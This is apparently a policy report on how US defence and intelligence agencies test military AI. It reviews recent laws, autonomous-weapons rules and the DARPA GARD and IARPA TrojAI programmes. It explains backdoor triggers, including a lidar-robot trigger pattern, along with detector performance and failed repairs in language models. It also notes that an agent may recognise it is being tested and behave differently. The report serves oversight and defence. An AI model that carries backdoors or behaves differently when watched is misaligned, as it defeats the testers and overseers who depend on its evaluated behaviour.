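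Lugo and Davis propose adding a route for AI within the existing pathway, which would require an annex on training data and written triggers for retraining, returning to an earlier model and renewing authorisation. These modest changes would settle in advance many questions that the supply vehicle's programme manager must now think to ask.

MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that the department's chief information officer has since issued an instruction, effective 8 September 2026, that requires teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. It also requires people to review any AI-generated change to a function that affects safety or security. These rules would help investigators trace a coding tool's mistakes, but they seem to be aimed at AI that writes software and may not cover the obstacle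 model inside the vehicle.

### What did Congress order?

Lugo and Davis worked from the documents listed in November 2025, just before Congress acted on some of the same problems. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the annual defence policy law, took effect on 18 December 2025. Five of its sections deal most directly with assessing AI.

| Section | Subject | Due by early December 2026 | Due later |
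|---|---|---|---|
| 1512 | AI security policy | Policy, 16 June; report to Congress, 31 August | None |
| 1513 | Security requirements for contractors | Progress report, 16 June | No later date for Congress |
| 1533 | Standard assessment of AI models | Team in place, 1 June | Lead organisations, 1 January 2027; framework, 1 June 2027; major systems assessed, 1 January 2028 |
| 1534 | Sandboxes | Task force, 1 April; briefing, 1 August | Task force ends, 1 January 2030 |
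| 1535 | Futures committee | Committee in place, 1 April | Report, 31 January 2027 |

In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the U.S. Congress ordered a department-wide policy on AI security. The policy must cover seven threats, including prompt injection, model extraction, tampering, attacks through suppliers, and model serialization attacks, in which someone hides harmful code in a model's file so that the code runs when a computer opens the file. The list doesn't mention evasion, the kind of attack made with a printed board. The list is not exhaustive, so the department could include evasion, but a policy limited to the seven named threats would focus on software and omit much of what could go wrong on the road.

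Section 1513 concerns the companies that build, store or host AI for the department. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that the department must write a security framework covering insiders, poisoned data and tampering, and apply it to contractors through the procurement rules or by similar means. The department must weigh how much the framework would slow AI down against how much it would improve security. The department's wording will determine whether the framework covers the small firm that labels the vehicle's recordings.

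The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) assigns the largest task. It creates a cross-department team, under the head of CDAO, to write one framework for assessing AI models. The framework must include performance standards, test procedures, security requirements and rules for documenting how developers built a model. The department must then use the framework to assess every "major" AI system.

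A system is major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, it supports military operations or another of the department's functions, and its failure or compromise could do serious harm through an information system that it belongs to or affects. Systems still in research or testing are exempt.

Maven and GenAI.mil easily meet the 500-user threshold, but the supply vehicle might not. One operator watches four vehicles, so if three operators take turns at each station and nobody else counts as a user, the Army would need 167 stations and 668 vehicles to reach the threshold. The number of users is a poor guide to the damage a weapon can do because, as Basumallik and colleagues point out, some of the most powerful systems may have very few users.

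If the framework arrives on time, the department will have only seven months to assess every major system. With 60 such systems, it would have to finish about two a week. A system that received a new model every 30 days would go through about seven versions in that time, and an assessment of the first might reveal little about the last.

Section 1534 calls for sandboxes, isolated computing environments where staff can try out AI without affecting real operations. A red team could use one to attack a copy of the intelligence assistant, but Basumallik and colleagues note that Congress put at least as much weight on familiarizing ordinary staff with AI.

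The U.S. Congress, in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), directed a committee of senior officials to plan for AI more advanced than any that now exists, including how to evaluate it and how people could override it. The Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, which has no staff or budget of its own. Basumallik and colleagues worry that its busy members will delegate the work to people with less power to settle disagreements.

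Seven of the dates in the table had passed by early December 2026, and no public account confirms that the department met any of them. Basumallik and colleagues found nothing published by 30 June to show whether the futures committee existed. The department may have met every deadline without a public record, since the act directs most of these updates to committees of Congress. The first deadline the public can firmly check is for the futures committee's report in January 2027, because the department must publish the report's unclassified part.

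Section 1533 is also weak here because it requires a briefing to Congress within 30 days after the department completes each step. If the department never completes a step, that clause never requires a briefing. Members of Congress would have to notice the missed date and ask.

### Who approves an autonomous weapon?

Autonomous weapons go through a separate review. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the department first issued the directive in November 2012. The current version dates from January 2023.

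The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not that a person control each shot. Basumallik and colleagues cite Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that a person could assess the situation and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates on its own.

A weapon that needs review must be approved twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. The first approval comes from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. All three officials must approve each time, so any of them can halt a weapon unless the Deputy Secretary waives the review for an urgent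 military need. Of the officials in the table, only the authorising official has as clear a veto.

Congress has gradually asked for more information about these decisions. Since fiscal 2024 the department has had to brief Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, and a year later Congress also required annual reports on approvals and deployments. The newest requirement, section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act, makes the department tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The department still tells the public little about which weapons have gone through review, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

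The directive would not apply to either of the invented systems. The supply vehicle has no weapon, and the assistant leaves the choice of target to people. The directive would not apply to Maven either, as officials describe it, because Maven's users select the targets and order the strikes. It is therefore a strong check on a fairly small group of systems. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive also has no specific testing protocols for AI.

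The presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year. The department does not appear to have published a new version by early December, though it may have one in draft.

Critics disagree about how much needs to change. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions while keeping the basic approach. The House version of the fiscal 2027 defence bill would give the department a year to revise its policy and would require procedures to identify the people who authorise, supervise and end each use of force. The Senate version is more detailed, but Basumallik and colleagues point out that it leaves the future of the waiver unclear.

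### How fast should new models reach the troops?

In the current AI strategy, which the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Hegseth directed CDAO to make it possible to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for buying models. He also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly. The board can waive any requirement that doesn't come from a statute, and can take other obstacles to higher officials.

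He mainly argues that military AI is a race in which delay has its own dangers. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Commercial models improve quickly, so troops using last year's model may be worse equipped than they need to be. He also wants units to try tools early, report problems within days and receive updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports a speech in which he included testing and authorisation among the barriers that the department now treats as operational risks.

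If an enemy has captured a vehicle and copied its obstacle model, replacing the model may defeat attacks designed against the copy. But attacks often work on similar models too, so a quick replacement with a similar one may give little protection. A new model can also have new weaknesses, which the enemy might find before the testers do.

Hegseth told CDAO to track the speed of deployment, the number of users and the effect on missions. He wants these figures to guide funding, so they will probably affect what programmes work on. The public part of the strategy does not require a similar count of successful attacks or dangerous errors. A programme manager who spends three extra weeks testing a model will look slow in the monthly report, which need not show what the testing prevented.

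The board can't cancel operational testing for major programmes or the assessments under section 1533, because statutes require both. It appears able to waive much of the department's manual on testing AI, including the detailed instructions to attack the model itself. The under secretary for research and engineering runs the board and oversees CDAO, the developmental test office and the Test Resource Management Center. The strategy doesn't require the board to publish its waivers, so outsiders can't tell whether it has ever excused a programme from testing a model.

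Kane and Chaudhry don't oppose the board, and they think many of the rules it removed were long overdue for removal. They object that the department hasn't built enough capacity to evaluate what it now adopts so quickly. In May, the department cleared more companies to supply its classified networks without adding evaluators, test infrastructure or lawyers to match. NSPM-11 made assurance one of its four pillars, but Kane and Chaudhry note that it named no office to do the work and directed no money to it.

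They also argue that hurried evaluation can slow adoption. If nobody knows where a model fails, officers will discover its failures themselves, stop trusting it and work around it. As evidence of unreliability, they cite a 2025 benchmark on which frontier models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Newer models may do better, and an assistant that retrieves documents has a different task, but the wide range is still a good reason to test each model on the work it will do.

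The department set July 2026 as the deadline for first demonstrations of its seven priority AI projects. According to Kane and Chaudhry, it missed the deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status by mid-August. The missed deadline suggests that waiving rules does not remove every cause of delay, although the strategy may have sped up other work.

The department now has fewer people to do independent oversight. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 46 people: 30 civilians, 15 members of the armed forces and one senior executive. Press reports at the time put its staff at 94, excluding contractors. DOT&E oversaw 173 systems that September, so the cut would raise the load from about 1.8 systems per person to 3.8. DOT&E later reported losing nearly 100 civilian posts. That figure doesn't fit these totals, perhaps because it counts different posts.

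Hegseth justified the cut by pointing to a review that had found redundant work and work the law didn't require, some of which may have been dispensable. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, has since found that the cuts limit DOT&E's oversight. Congress has protected one part of the workforce. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) explains that the Secretary must give Congress a formal certification before eliminating certain red teams that support operational tests.

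In October 2026 GAO published a survey of officials who work on 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the 10 had identified risks in using their systems in operations. Four said their requirements did not align with the department's 2021 principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their systems continuously after deployment. Those principles come from a memorandum, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said that a memorandum is not a binding instruction.

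Ten projects are too few to represent 300. Even if GAO had chosen them at random, three out of 10 would be consistent with anything from about 7% to 65% of all projects. Some were also at an early stage, when a team may reasonably not have settled its monitoring plans. The staffing figures are firmer evidence. The division that helps staff apply the principles had permission to hire 10 people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026, and GAO thought the department was unlikely to fill the rest. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to address the shortage and clarify the responsibilities of the office that oversees AI policy.

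Some of the delay comes from administrative procedures rather than careful testing. Courtney (2026) estimates in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that permission to operate on a service's network routinely takes three to six months or longer, so a model could be several versions out of date before anyone may use it. The services also repeat each other's work. If the Air Force certifies a model that predicts engine faults and the Navy wants to adapt it for ship turbines, the Navy's testers are not required even to read the Air Force's evidence. The Barrier Removal Board can waive a rule in one such case, but the next programme has to request its own waiver.

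Courtney, a Navy officer, proposes a tiered certification that every service would accept, with adversarial security tests as part of operational testing. This could save months without lowering the standard of evidence. The services would first have to agree on what counts as enough evidence, and GAO found in 2023 that the department lacked common guidance even on how to buy AI. Some tests would also have to be specific to each deployment. The Army already requires a new authorisation when a program moves from its office network to equipment in the field. A new test is well worth the time when an obstacle model is about to run on a smaller computer in a dusty vehicle.

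## What do research agencies and science offices contribute?

Research agencies and science offices discover weaknesses in AI models and build tools to help testers look for them. Basic researchers find a weakness, applied researchers turn it into a repeatable test, and a test organisation then has to adopt the test and run it on real systems. Work on backdoors has clearly passed through the first two stages. Gu and colleagues demonstrated the attack in 2017, and from 2020 the intelligence agencies' research arm paid teams to build detectors and compared them. There is much less published information about who now uses those detectors on military systems.

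Within the Defense Department, the Army Research Office, the Office of Naval Research and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research fund basic research, mostly at universities. The services' own laboratories do more of the applied work, and the assistant secretary for science and technology oversees policy for both. If a university group with an Army grant discovered a new way to hide a rock from lidar, the supply vehicle's testers couldn't do much with it until somebody had turned it into software, sample data and a procedure. Two recent programmes, GARD and TrojAI, did this kind of work.

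### GARD and defences against deception

DARPA (2019) created Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) because existing defences protected models only against specific attacks their designers already knew about. GARD was meant to produce defences against broad categories of attack. Intel (2020) and the Georgia Institute of Technology led one of its teams in a four-year effort announced in April 2020. The programme wound down in fiscal 2024.

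According to DARPA's *GARD*, researchers had often evaluated defences with simplistic measures that might have little to do with security. The GARD programme therefore built a shared testbed called Armory. Researchers can use it to run known attacks against a defence in a chosen scenario, then change the scenario and repeat the attacks (DARPA, 2021). This lets two laboratories compare their defences under the same conditions. Armory takes its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that predates GARD and covers evasion, poisoning, extraction and attempts to infer what was in the training data. MITRE generated datasets and scenarios for the testbed (ExecutiveGov, 2021).

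GARD also released APRICOT, a dataset for studying how well printed patches fool object detectors in the real world. Google's researchers contributed training material and a set of "test dummies", each built on a common idea for a defence. A researcher who has broken several of these dummies is less likely to trust their own defence just because the first attack on it failed.

The vehicle's testers could use much of this, but they would have to replace the sample images with the vehicle's own recordings and write scenarios for dirt tracks and dust. They could then use Armory to repeat the same attacks on every new version of the obstacle model. Armory would not test whether the vehicle stops in time, which depends on the tracker and the brakes.

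In March 2024 Matt Turek, a deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, announced that DARPA had given some of the tools to CDAO. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) quotes him calling the programme's defences "state-of-the-art". DARPA's public summary of GARD gives no figures for how much those defences reduced the success of attacks, so outsiders can judge his claim less easily than the testbed, which anyone can download and run.

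Turek expected that CDAO could adapt the tools for military use and share them across the department. Operational testers also knew about the research, since two years earlier the operational test director's office had posted a summary of it, the U.S. Department of Defense's *GARD* (2022). But CDAO mostly advises other test organisations, so giving it a testbed lets programme offices use the testbed but does not oblige them to.

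### TrojAI and the search for hidden triggers

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, ran a program called Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI). "Trojan" is another word for a backdoor.

IARPA announced the TrojAI programme in February 2019, started it in 2020 and extended it in 2022. In May 2025, Peraton's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves 'Massive Scientific Impact'* (2025) described it as nearly complete. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) set out the results in January 2026. According to IARPA's *TrojAI* (2024), the main research contracts went to teams led by ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International.

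The programme set these teams a problem that buyers of AI often face. A buyer receives a finished model and wants to know whether it contains a backdoor. The buyer can examine the model's weights but has little or no access to the data and methods used to produce it. The teams had to write software that took in a model and returned the probability that it contained a backdoor.

NIST and three other test partners created the models. In each round, they trained clean and backdoored models for one kind of task and divided them into training, test and holdout sets. The teams received the training set. NIST kept the test set on its own computers and let teams submit detectors roughly every 12 hours. It used the holdout set to check whether a team had tuned its software to the test set through repeated submissions. Each detector ran in a sealed environment with no internet connection, so the team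 could not see the test models or intervene during the run.

The tasks began with image classification in 2020 and later included object detection, language, malware and simulated robots. In one experiment, the testers planted a backdoor in a simulated robot that used lidar to drive towards a target and avoid moving obstacles. When the obstacles flanked or followed the robot in a particular pattern, it pursued them instead of the target. Such a trigger would worry the supply vehicle's testers because two motorcycles could form the pattern without anyone placing a strange object beside the road.

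### How the scoring changed

TrojAI first scored detectors by cross-entropy. If $t$ is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one, and $q$ is the probability of a backdoor that the detector reports, the penalty for one model is

$$-\big[\,t\ln q + (1-t)\ln(1-q)\,\big]$$

The test team averaged the penalty over all models, so lower scores were better. Confident mistakes carried a heavy penalty, and the teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities rather than improving their detectors.

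Suppose there are 50 clean and 50 backdoored models. One detector gives every backdoored model a 0.6 probability of being backdoored and every clean model 0.4. It separates the two groups perfectly, but its average penalty is 0.51. Another detector gives 0.99 to 45 of the backdoored models and 0.01 to the other five and all the clean models. Its average penalty is 0.24, so cross-entropy ranks it higher even though it misses a tenth of the backdoors.

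The programme later switched to the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUC} = \Pr(q_{\text{backdoored}} > q_{\text{clean}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(q_{\text{backdoored}} = q_{\text{clean}})$$

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The cautious detector in the example scores 1 and the confident one scores 0.95.

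AUC is a better way to compare research methods, but a test organisation needs a decision for each model, and therefore a threshold above which it investigates or rejects one. AUC doesn't supply that threshold. It also hides the effect of how rare backdoors are. One TrojAI dataset had backdoors in 144 of its 288 models, whereas a programme office might expect them in far fewer. If a share $r$ of models have backdoors, and a detector flags a share $d$ of those and a share $f$ of clean models, the chance that a flagged model really has a backdoor is

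$$\Pr(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{r\,d}{r\,d + (1-r)\,f}$$

With $d$ at 90% and $f$ at 10%, a flagged model has a backdoor 90% of the time if half of all models have one, but only about 8% of the time if one model in 100 does. In the second case, testers would need another method to check the flagged models, or they would reject about eleven clean models for every backdoored one they caught.

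### What the detectors could find

The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights without running the model. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input pattern that would make the model misbehave as if it had a backdoor. It takes much more computing, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful of the two, particularly as the models grew larger.

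The table shows the results of one team's weight analysis in seven later rounds.

| What the models did | AUC |
|---|---|
| Detect malware (three rounds) | 0.99, 0.99 and 0.72 |
| Control a simulated agent (two rounds) | 0.99 and 0.95 |
| Process language | 0.95 |
| Detect objects in images | 0.75 |

The second-weakest results came from object detection, the task closest to the supply vehicle's. Given one backdoored and one clean object detector, this method would score the backdoored one higher three times out of four. Other methods may do better, but a strong average across all seven rounds would be a poor reason to trust weight analysis on the vehicle.

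Weight analysis also becomes less reliable as models get larger, because an attacker can spread many tiny changes across the extra numbers. If the contractor adapted a public model, testers can subtract the public version's numbers from those in the vehicle's model and look for odd changes. Reese and colleagues found that this made detection significantly easier. A programme office could cheaply improve its chances of finding a backdoor by requiring the contractor to name the model it started from and keep a copy, though the comparison would miss a backdoor already in the public version.

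When the test team ran detectors built for each of three image rounds on models from the other two, several that had done well in their own round did poorly. Some teams improved with practice, but the detectors remained very sensitive to details such as how long a model had been trained. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, so a test organisation would do well to adopt detectors from more than one team.

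Reese and colleagues also found "natural" trojans in clean models. A model trained on photographs of cows in fields, for example, may learn to associate grass with cows, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut much as he would a planted trigger. Detectors frequently flagged such models. These are false alarms for research on sabotage, and an investigator trying to find out whether the labelling firm had employed a saboteur would need to distinguish natural trojans from planted ones. The supply vehicle's testers would want to know about the shortcut whether or not someone had planted it.

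A recovered trigger is more useful if a person can recognise it. In one experiment, researchers turned the rough patterns found by trigger inversion into clearer pictures and asked 100 people to identify each from a list of eight options. Participants correctly identified a clownfish 92% of the time, but wood grain only 5%. An officer deciding whether to reject an expensive model would probably find a recognisable picture more persuasive than a score of 0.93.

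### Weak triggers and incomplete repairs

Most TrojAI models had triggers that worked nearly every time, but an attacker may not need a trigger that reliable. If a trigger had a one-in-five chance of stopping each supply vehicle, independently of the others, it would stop at least one vehicle in a convoy of ten about 89% of the time. The Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, tested whether detectors could find backdoors with less reliable triggers.

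For models that answered questions about a text, the detectors did almost as well as before, with a median loss in AUC of less than 0.05. For large language models, the four best detectors had all scored a perfect 1 on the original test set, but on models with less reliable triggers their scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. A perfect score in a competition can therefore depend on the kind of backdoor the organisers planted. The experiment included only 12 such language models, too few to show how often detectors would fail in general.

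Towards the end, TrojAI also tried to remove backdoors, since discarding a large model is expensive. The test team scored each repair by its fidelity, where $s$ is the trigger's success rate and $a$ is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{s_{\text{before}} - s_{\text{after}}}{s_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{a_{\text{after}}}{a_{\text{before}}}$$

A repair that cuts the backdoor's success rate from 98% to 7% and the model's accuracy from 99% to 96% scores 0.90. The score would be close to zero if the repair removed the backdoor but left the model highly inaccurate.

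A method from SRI International that corrects the effects of suspicious inputs while the model is running scored 0.97 on image models. With this method, the triggers worked 7% of the time, and the models kept 96% accuracy on ordinary images. A simpler method, removing some of the models' parameters, scored 0.52. SRI developed its method using poisoned images from an earlier dataset, so an unfamiliar trigger could be harder to suppress.

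Repairs to language models were much less successful. In results from December 2024, the best entry scored 0.52, only slightly more than the 0.45 scored by NIST's example code. The triggers still worked about 66% of the time. Even 0.52 overstates the success of the repairs, because the average included clean models, which had no backdoor to remove. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal remains unsolved and that large language models present "a security crisis". If testers find a backdoor in the intelligence assistant's model, the safest response is probably to replace the model.

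TrojAI produced public datasets, the teams' published methods and the open-source software that NIST used to run the competition. Researchers can still use the datasets to compare new detectors. But for a military test, testers would have to train clean and backdoored versions of the system's own model, choose a detection threshold and measure how often the detector is wrong.

### What the Energy Department's laboratories add

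Sandia National Laboratories was one of TrojAI's test partners, and seven of its staff co-wrote the final report. Sandia belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. The administration's laboratories have long done classified work and tested equipment that must almost never fail. The Energy Department's Office of Science mainly funds unclassified basic research, and its laboratories operate some of the world's most powerful computers.

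Access to computing power could matter a great deal for backdoor research. NIST ran TrojAI's evaluations on a server with six graphics processors, which it later replaced with four newer ones. The programme trained most of its smaller models from scratch, but it adapted existing language models because even the smaller ones were too expensive to train that way. It lists models with more than seven billion adjustable numbers among the areas still to explore. The commercial models the military uses are probably much larger.

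A national laboratory could use its large computers to create backdoored versions of larger models, and it could test detectors on classified data that NIST's public competition could not use. But it could not afford to train hundreds of versions of a frontier model from scratch, so it would have to adapt copies of one original. A detector that worked on those copies might fail on a model trained separately.

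Military testers also don't have to use the laboratories' methods, even when the laboratories are involved. A programme office can ask Sandia for help and pay for it, but the service's test command is still responsible for the operational test. The Energy Department's own duties under NSPM-11 concern coordination between agencies.

### Federally funded centres and their independence

Sandia, the Software Engineering Institute and Lincoln Laboratory, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology operates, are federally funded research and development centres, and MITRE runs centres of this kind. A non-government organisation runs each centre under a long-term agreement with a federal sponsor. Federal rules generally prevent the centres from competing with companies for ordinary contracts, so an agency can show them sensitive data and a contractor's trade secrets with less risk that they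 will use the information to win business. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, a TrojAI partner, is a similar institution attached to a university.

These centres can keep specialists together for longer than a research programme lasts and move knowledge between stages. MITRE, for example, helped build GARD's testbed, maintains the ATLAS catalogue of attacks and has its own red team. An engineer who has worked on all three should find it easier than a newly hired range tester to turn a published attack into a usable test.

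A centre that is independent of a contractor may still depend on its sponsor. If the Software Engineering Institute tested the supply vehicle, it would have no reason to help the manufacturer, but the Defense Department funds the institute and might want the vehicle to succeed. An agency can get a favourable result without asking for one, by choosing a narrow question, forbidding publication, or giving the next assignment to a less critical tester.

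The institute's experiment showed that TrojAI's best language-model detectors could do little better than guess, and IARPA published the finding. This suggests that a government-funded centre can report unwelcome results. But IARPA's programme manager is the first author of the final report, which calls the programme successful "in achieving its core objectives". Readers can check much of the evidence because the datasets are public, which they could not do for a classified assessment of a vehicle.

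A centre can also rely too much on its own tools. If MITRE assessed a vehicle with scenarios it had designed, it might overlook attacks that the scenarios left out. A programme office could reduce this risk by having one organisation design the tests and another run them and, for the most dangerous systems, having a third review both. It should also ask who pays each organisation, who can suppress the report and whether the assessor worked on the design.

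### Why a research tool may never become a routine test

Test organisations need tools for decades, but the research programmes that build them end sooner. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for fiscal 2025, because the programme was finishing. Its fiscal 2025 request included an additional $310 million for AI Forward, DARPA's wider effort to develop trustworthy AI. The end of GARD's funding doesn't mean that DARPA had lost interest in deception, but money for new research doesn't maintain an old testbed. Someone has to update Armory when its software library changes and add attacks that researchers publish after the contracts end.

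The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* lists basic research, applied research and advanced technology development as separate budget activities, numbered 6.1 to 6.3. In May 2026, a subcommittee proposed language that would have the under secretary for research and engineering review each service's proposed spending on all three and certify whether it was adequate. The Secretary would have to tell Congress about any budget the under secretary found inadequate.

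This might protect research from cuts, but the certification would stop at 6.3. Money for training range staff, collecting new test data and answering users' questions generally has to come from elsewhere. A laboratory may therefore have no budget to support a tool after its programme ends, and a test command may have none to finish developing it, so each can reasonably regard the remaining work as the other's job.

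Two other sections of the House language might help a little. One would require a searchable list of test facilities, including those at universities and other federal agencies, within 180 days of enactment. The other would have the Defense Innovation Unit work with the services' acquisition officials to turn promising technology into funded programmes. A test director could use the list to find a laboratory with the right equipment, but would still have to persuade a programme office to pay for testing.

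Research software is often difficult for anyone but its authors to run. According to Reese and colleagues, it is commonly designed to run with a researcher on hand to deal with problems. TrojAI's teams had to package their detectors so that NIST could run them without help, which took a lot of effort but should make the results easier to transfer. A test command could ask for the same thing in every research contract. It would need to join the programme early enough to specify the packaging, which would make it more likely to get a test that suits its computers and staff.

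GARD and TrojAI published many of their tools, which allowed outside researchers to check them and contribute ideas. An enemy can also download a public detector and adjust a backdoor until the detector misses it. Test organisations can keep their thresholds and some of their methods secret, but this slows the process because the researchers, like the engineers behind a classified targeting model, may not learn how their tools failed.

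Programmes may also be too short for the problem. TrojAI began when image classifiers were the obvious concern. It could start work on large language models only after Meta released models with public weights in February 2023, when much of the programme was already over. Its researchers write that the programme "is ending too soon". They expect other work at DARPA and IARPA to continue it but do not name a direct successor. Doubleday's *IARPA looks to next round of AI cybersecurity research* reports that IARPA was considering how to stop language models from leaking secrets, which is a different problem.

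DARPA's SABER programme examines whether attacks work on complete systems. Another recent DARPA programme deals with longer-term research. *AI Forge* (2026) announced it as a joint effort with the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of university science, in collaboration with CAISI. The research aims to make models easier to understand, keep them under control and make them resistant to attack. DARPA does not describe the programme as a continuation of GARD. Universities will lead the projects and are meant to get access to the large models and computers that TrojAI lacked. A non-profit was to start running the partnership in summer 2026.

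At a workshop in January 2026, eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies discussed which problems mattered most. DARPA argues that companies neglect some of these problems because the solutions have no immediate commercial value. One of the resulting research challenges is to design evaluations that predict how an AI agent will perform in real use. Current benchmarks often fail to do this, and a capable agent may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Another challenge is to compare the behaviour of successive versions of a model and record where each part came from, which would help testers decide which tests to repeat after an update.

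Involving the agencies' AI officers should make the research more relevant than a purely academic agenda would. But an AI officer usually promotes and buys AI, and may not know what tests a range can run in a week. AI Forge would be more likely to change test practice if a named test organisation agreed in advance to try the result of each evaluation project. DARPA plans to revise the challenges every six months, so the first revision is due in December 2026.

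## How do defence, intelligence and civilian agencies coordinate?

Defence, intelligence and civilian agencies coordinate their assessments of AI through two presidential memoranda of June 2026, a committee that sets security rules for the government's most sensitive computer systems, and voluntary agreements with AI companies. The National Security Agency (NSA), which belongs to both the Defense Department and the intelligence community, has become the main link between the agencies. Its tests of commercial models are secret, so outsiders can see each agency's assigned role but very little of what the agencies have found.

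No agency could assess the intelligence assistant alone. The targeting staff know which facts a summary must include and what could happen if it leaves out a clinic. Intelligence agencies study the enemy and may learn that it has started planting documents. The Energy Department has some of the world's fastest computers, and scientists with the clearances to judge whether a model's answers reveal nuclear secrets. AI companies have agreed to let Commerce Department testers examine new models. The company that built the assistant's language model has the weights, the training data and a record of every change.

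### From NSM-25 to NSPM-11

In October 2024 President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which made the AI Safety Institute, a small office within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's main contact with companies for voluntary tests of frontier models. The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NSM-25 also required the NSA and the Energy Department to develop classified tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or nuclear weapons. Companies could therefore deal mainly with one civilian office, while agencies with the right clearances handled the classified testing.

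President Trump replaced NSM-25 on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He addressed it to 15 officials, but not to the Commerce Secretary. It directs the Director of National Intelligence and the Defense Secretary, acting through the NSA's director, to write standard test methods.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) justifies the change by claiming that NSM-25 burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and left them dangerously dependent on single suppliers. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* presents assessments by two former officials. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, describes a move from voluntary testing through a civilian standards body to "in-house" testing, with assurance as a term of the contract. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's office for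 emerging capabilities policy, finds more continuity than change, particularly in the emphasis on human accountability. Both may be right, since they discuss different parts of the policy. However, NSM-25 had already asked the NSA for classified tests, so the larger changes are probably Commerce's smaller role and the government's greater use of contracts.

Contracts could give testers the advance notice they need of changes to a model. Under NSPM-11, agencies must make sure that no company can disable or materially modify a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Testers of the assistant could then repeat their tests before its model changed. The rule could also delay repairs, because a company that discovered a flaw would need approval before it changed the military's copy.

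Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They may grant waivers of up to a year for testing, among other reasons, so evaluators could keep a banned company's model for comparison.

### What was due, and what has appeared

The table lists the duties in NSPM-11 that bear most directly on assessment. It also lists a classified annex, which may contain more such duties. National security systems, which would include the intelligence assistant, are government computer systems that handle classified information or are essential to intelligence work, military command or weapons.

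| Duty | Who must do it | Due in 2026 | Public evidence by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy for governing AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office | 3 September | No published policy |
| Classified annex | Nobody named | 3 September | None, as expected for a secret document |
| Computing roadmap, including an AI test range | The president's science adviser and the budget office | 3 September | No published roadmap |
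| Partnerships with companies, which may include joint red teaming | Defense and Energy Secretaries, Director of National Intelligence and NSA, through the AI Security Center | 3 October | No list of partners |
| Shared exchanges of data and models | The same four officials | 3 October | No announcement |
| Joint strategy for AI risk, with basic security practices | Defense Secretary, Director of National Intelligence and NSA | 3 October | No published strategy |
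| Standard TEVV methods | Defense Secretary, through the NSA, and Director of National Intelligence | 3 October | No published methods |

The agencies may have met their deadlines even though the documents are not public. The officials responsible for the TEVV methods had to submit them by 3 October to the science adviser and the National Cyber Director, who would review them before any publication. The memorandum sets no deadline for the review and allows the methods to be classified. Four White House officials must review the risk strategy in the same way. Either document could be finished and awaiting review, or already in use on secret networks.

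The governance policy is more likely to be late. The committee and the budget office had to issue it by 3 September, not just submit it, and were supposed to make it as consistent as possible with the civilian rules, which are public. But they may have circulated it only to the agencies concerned.

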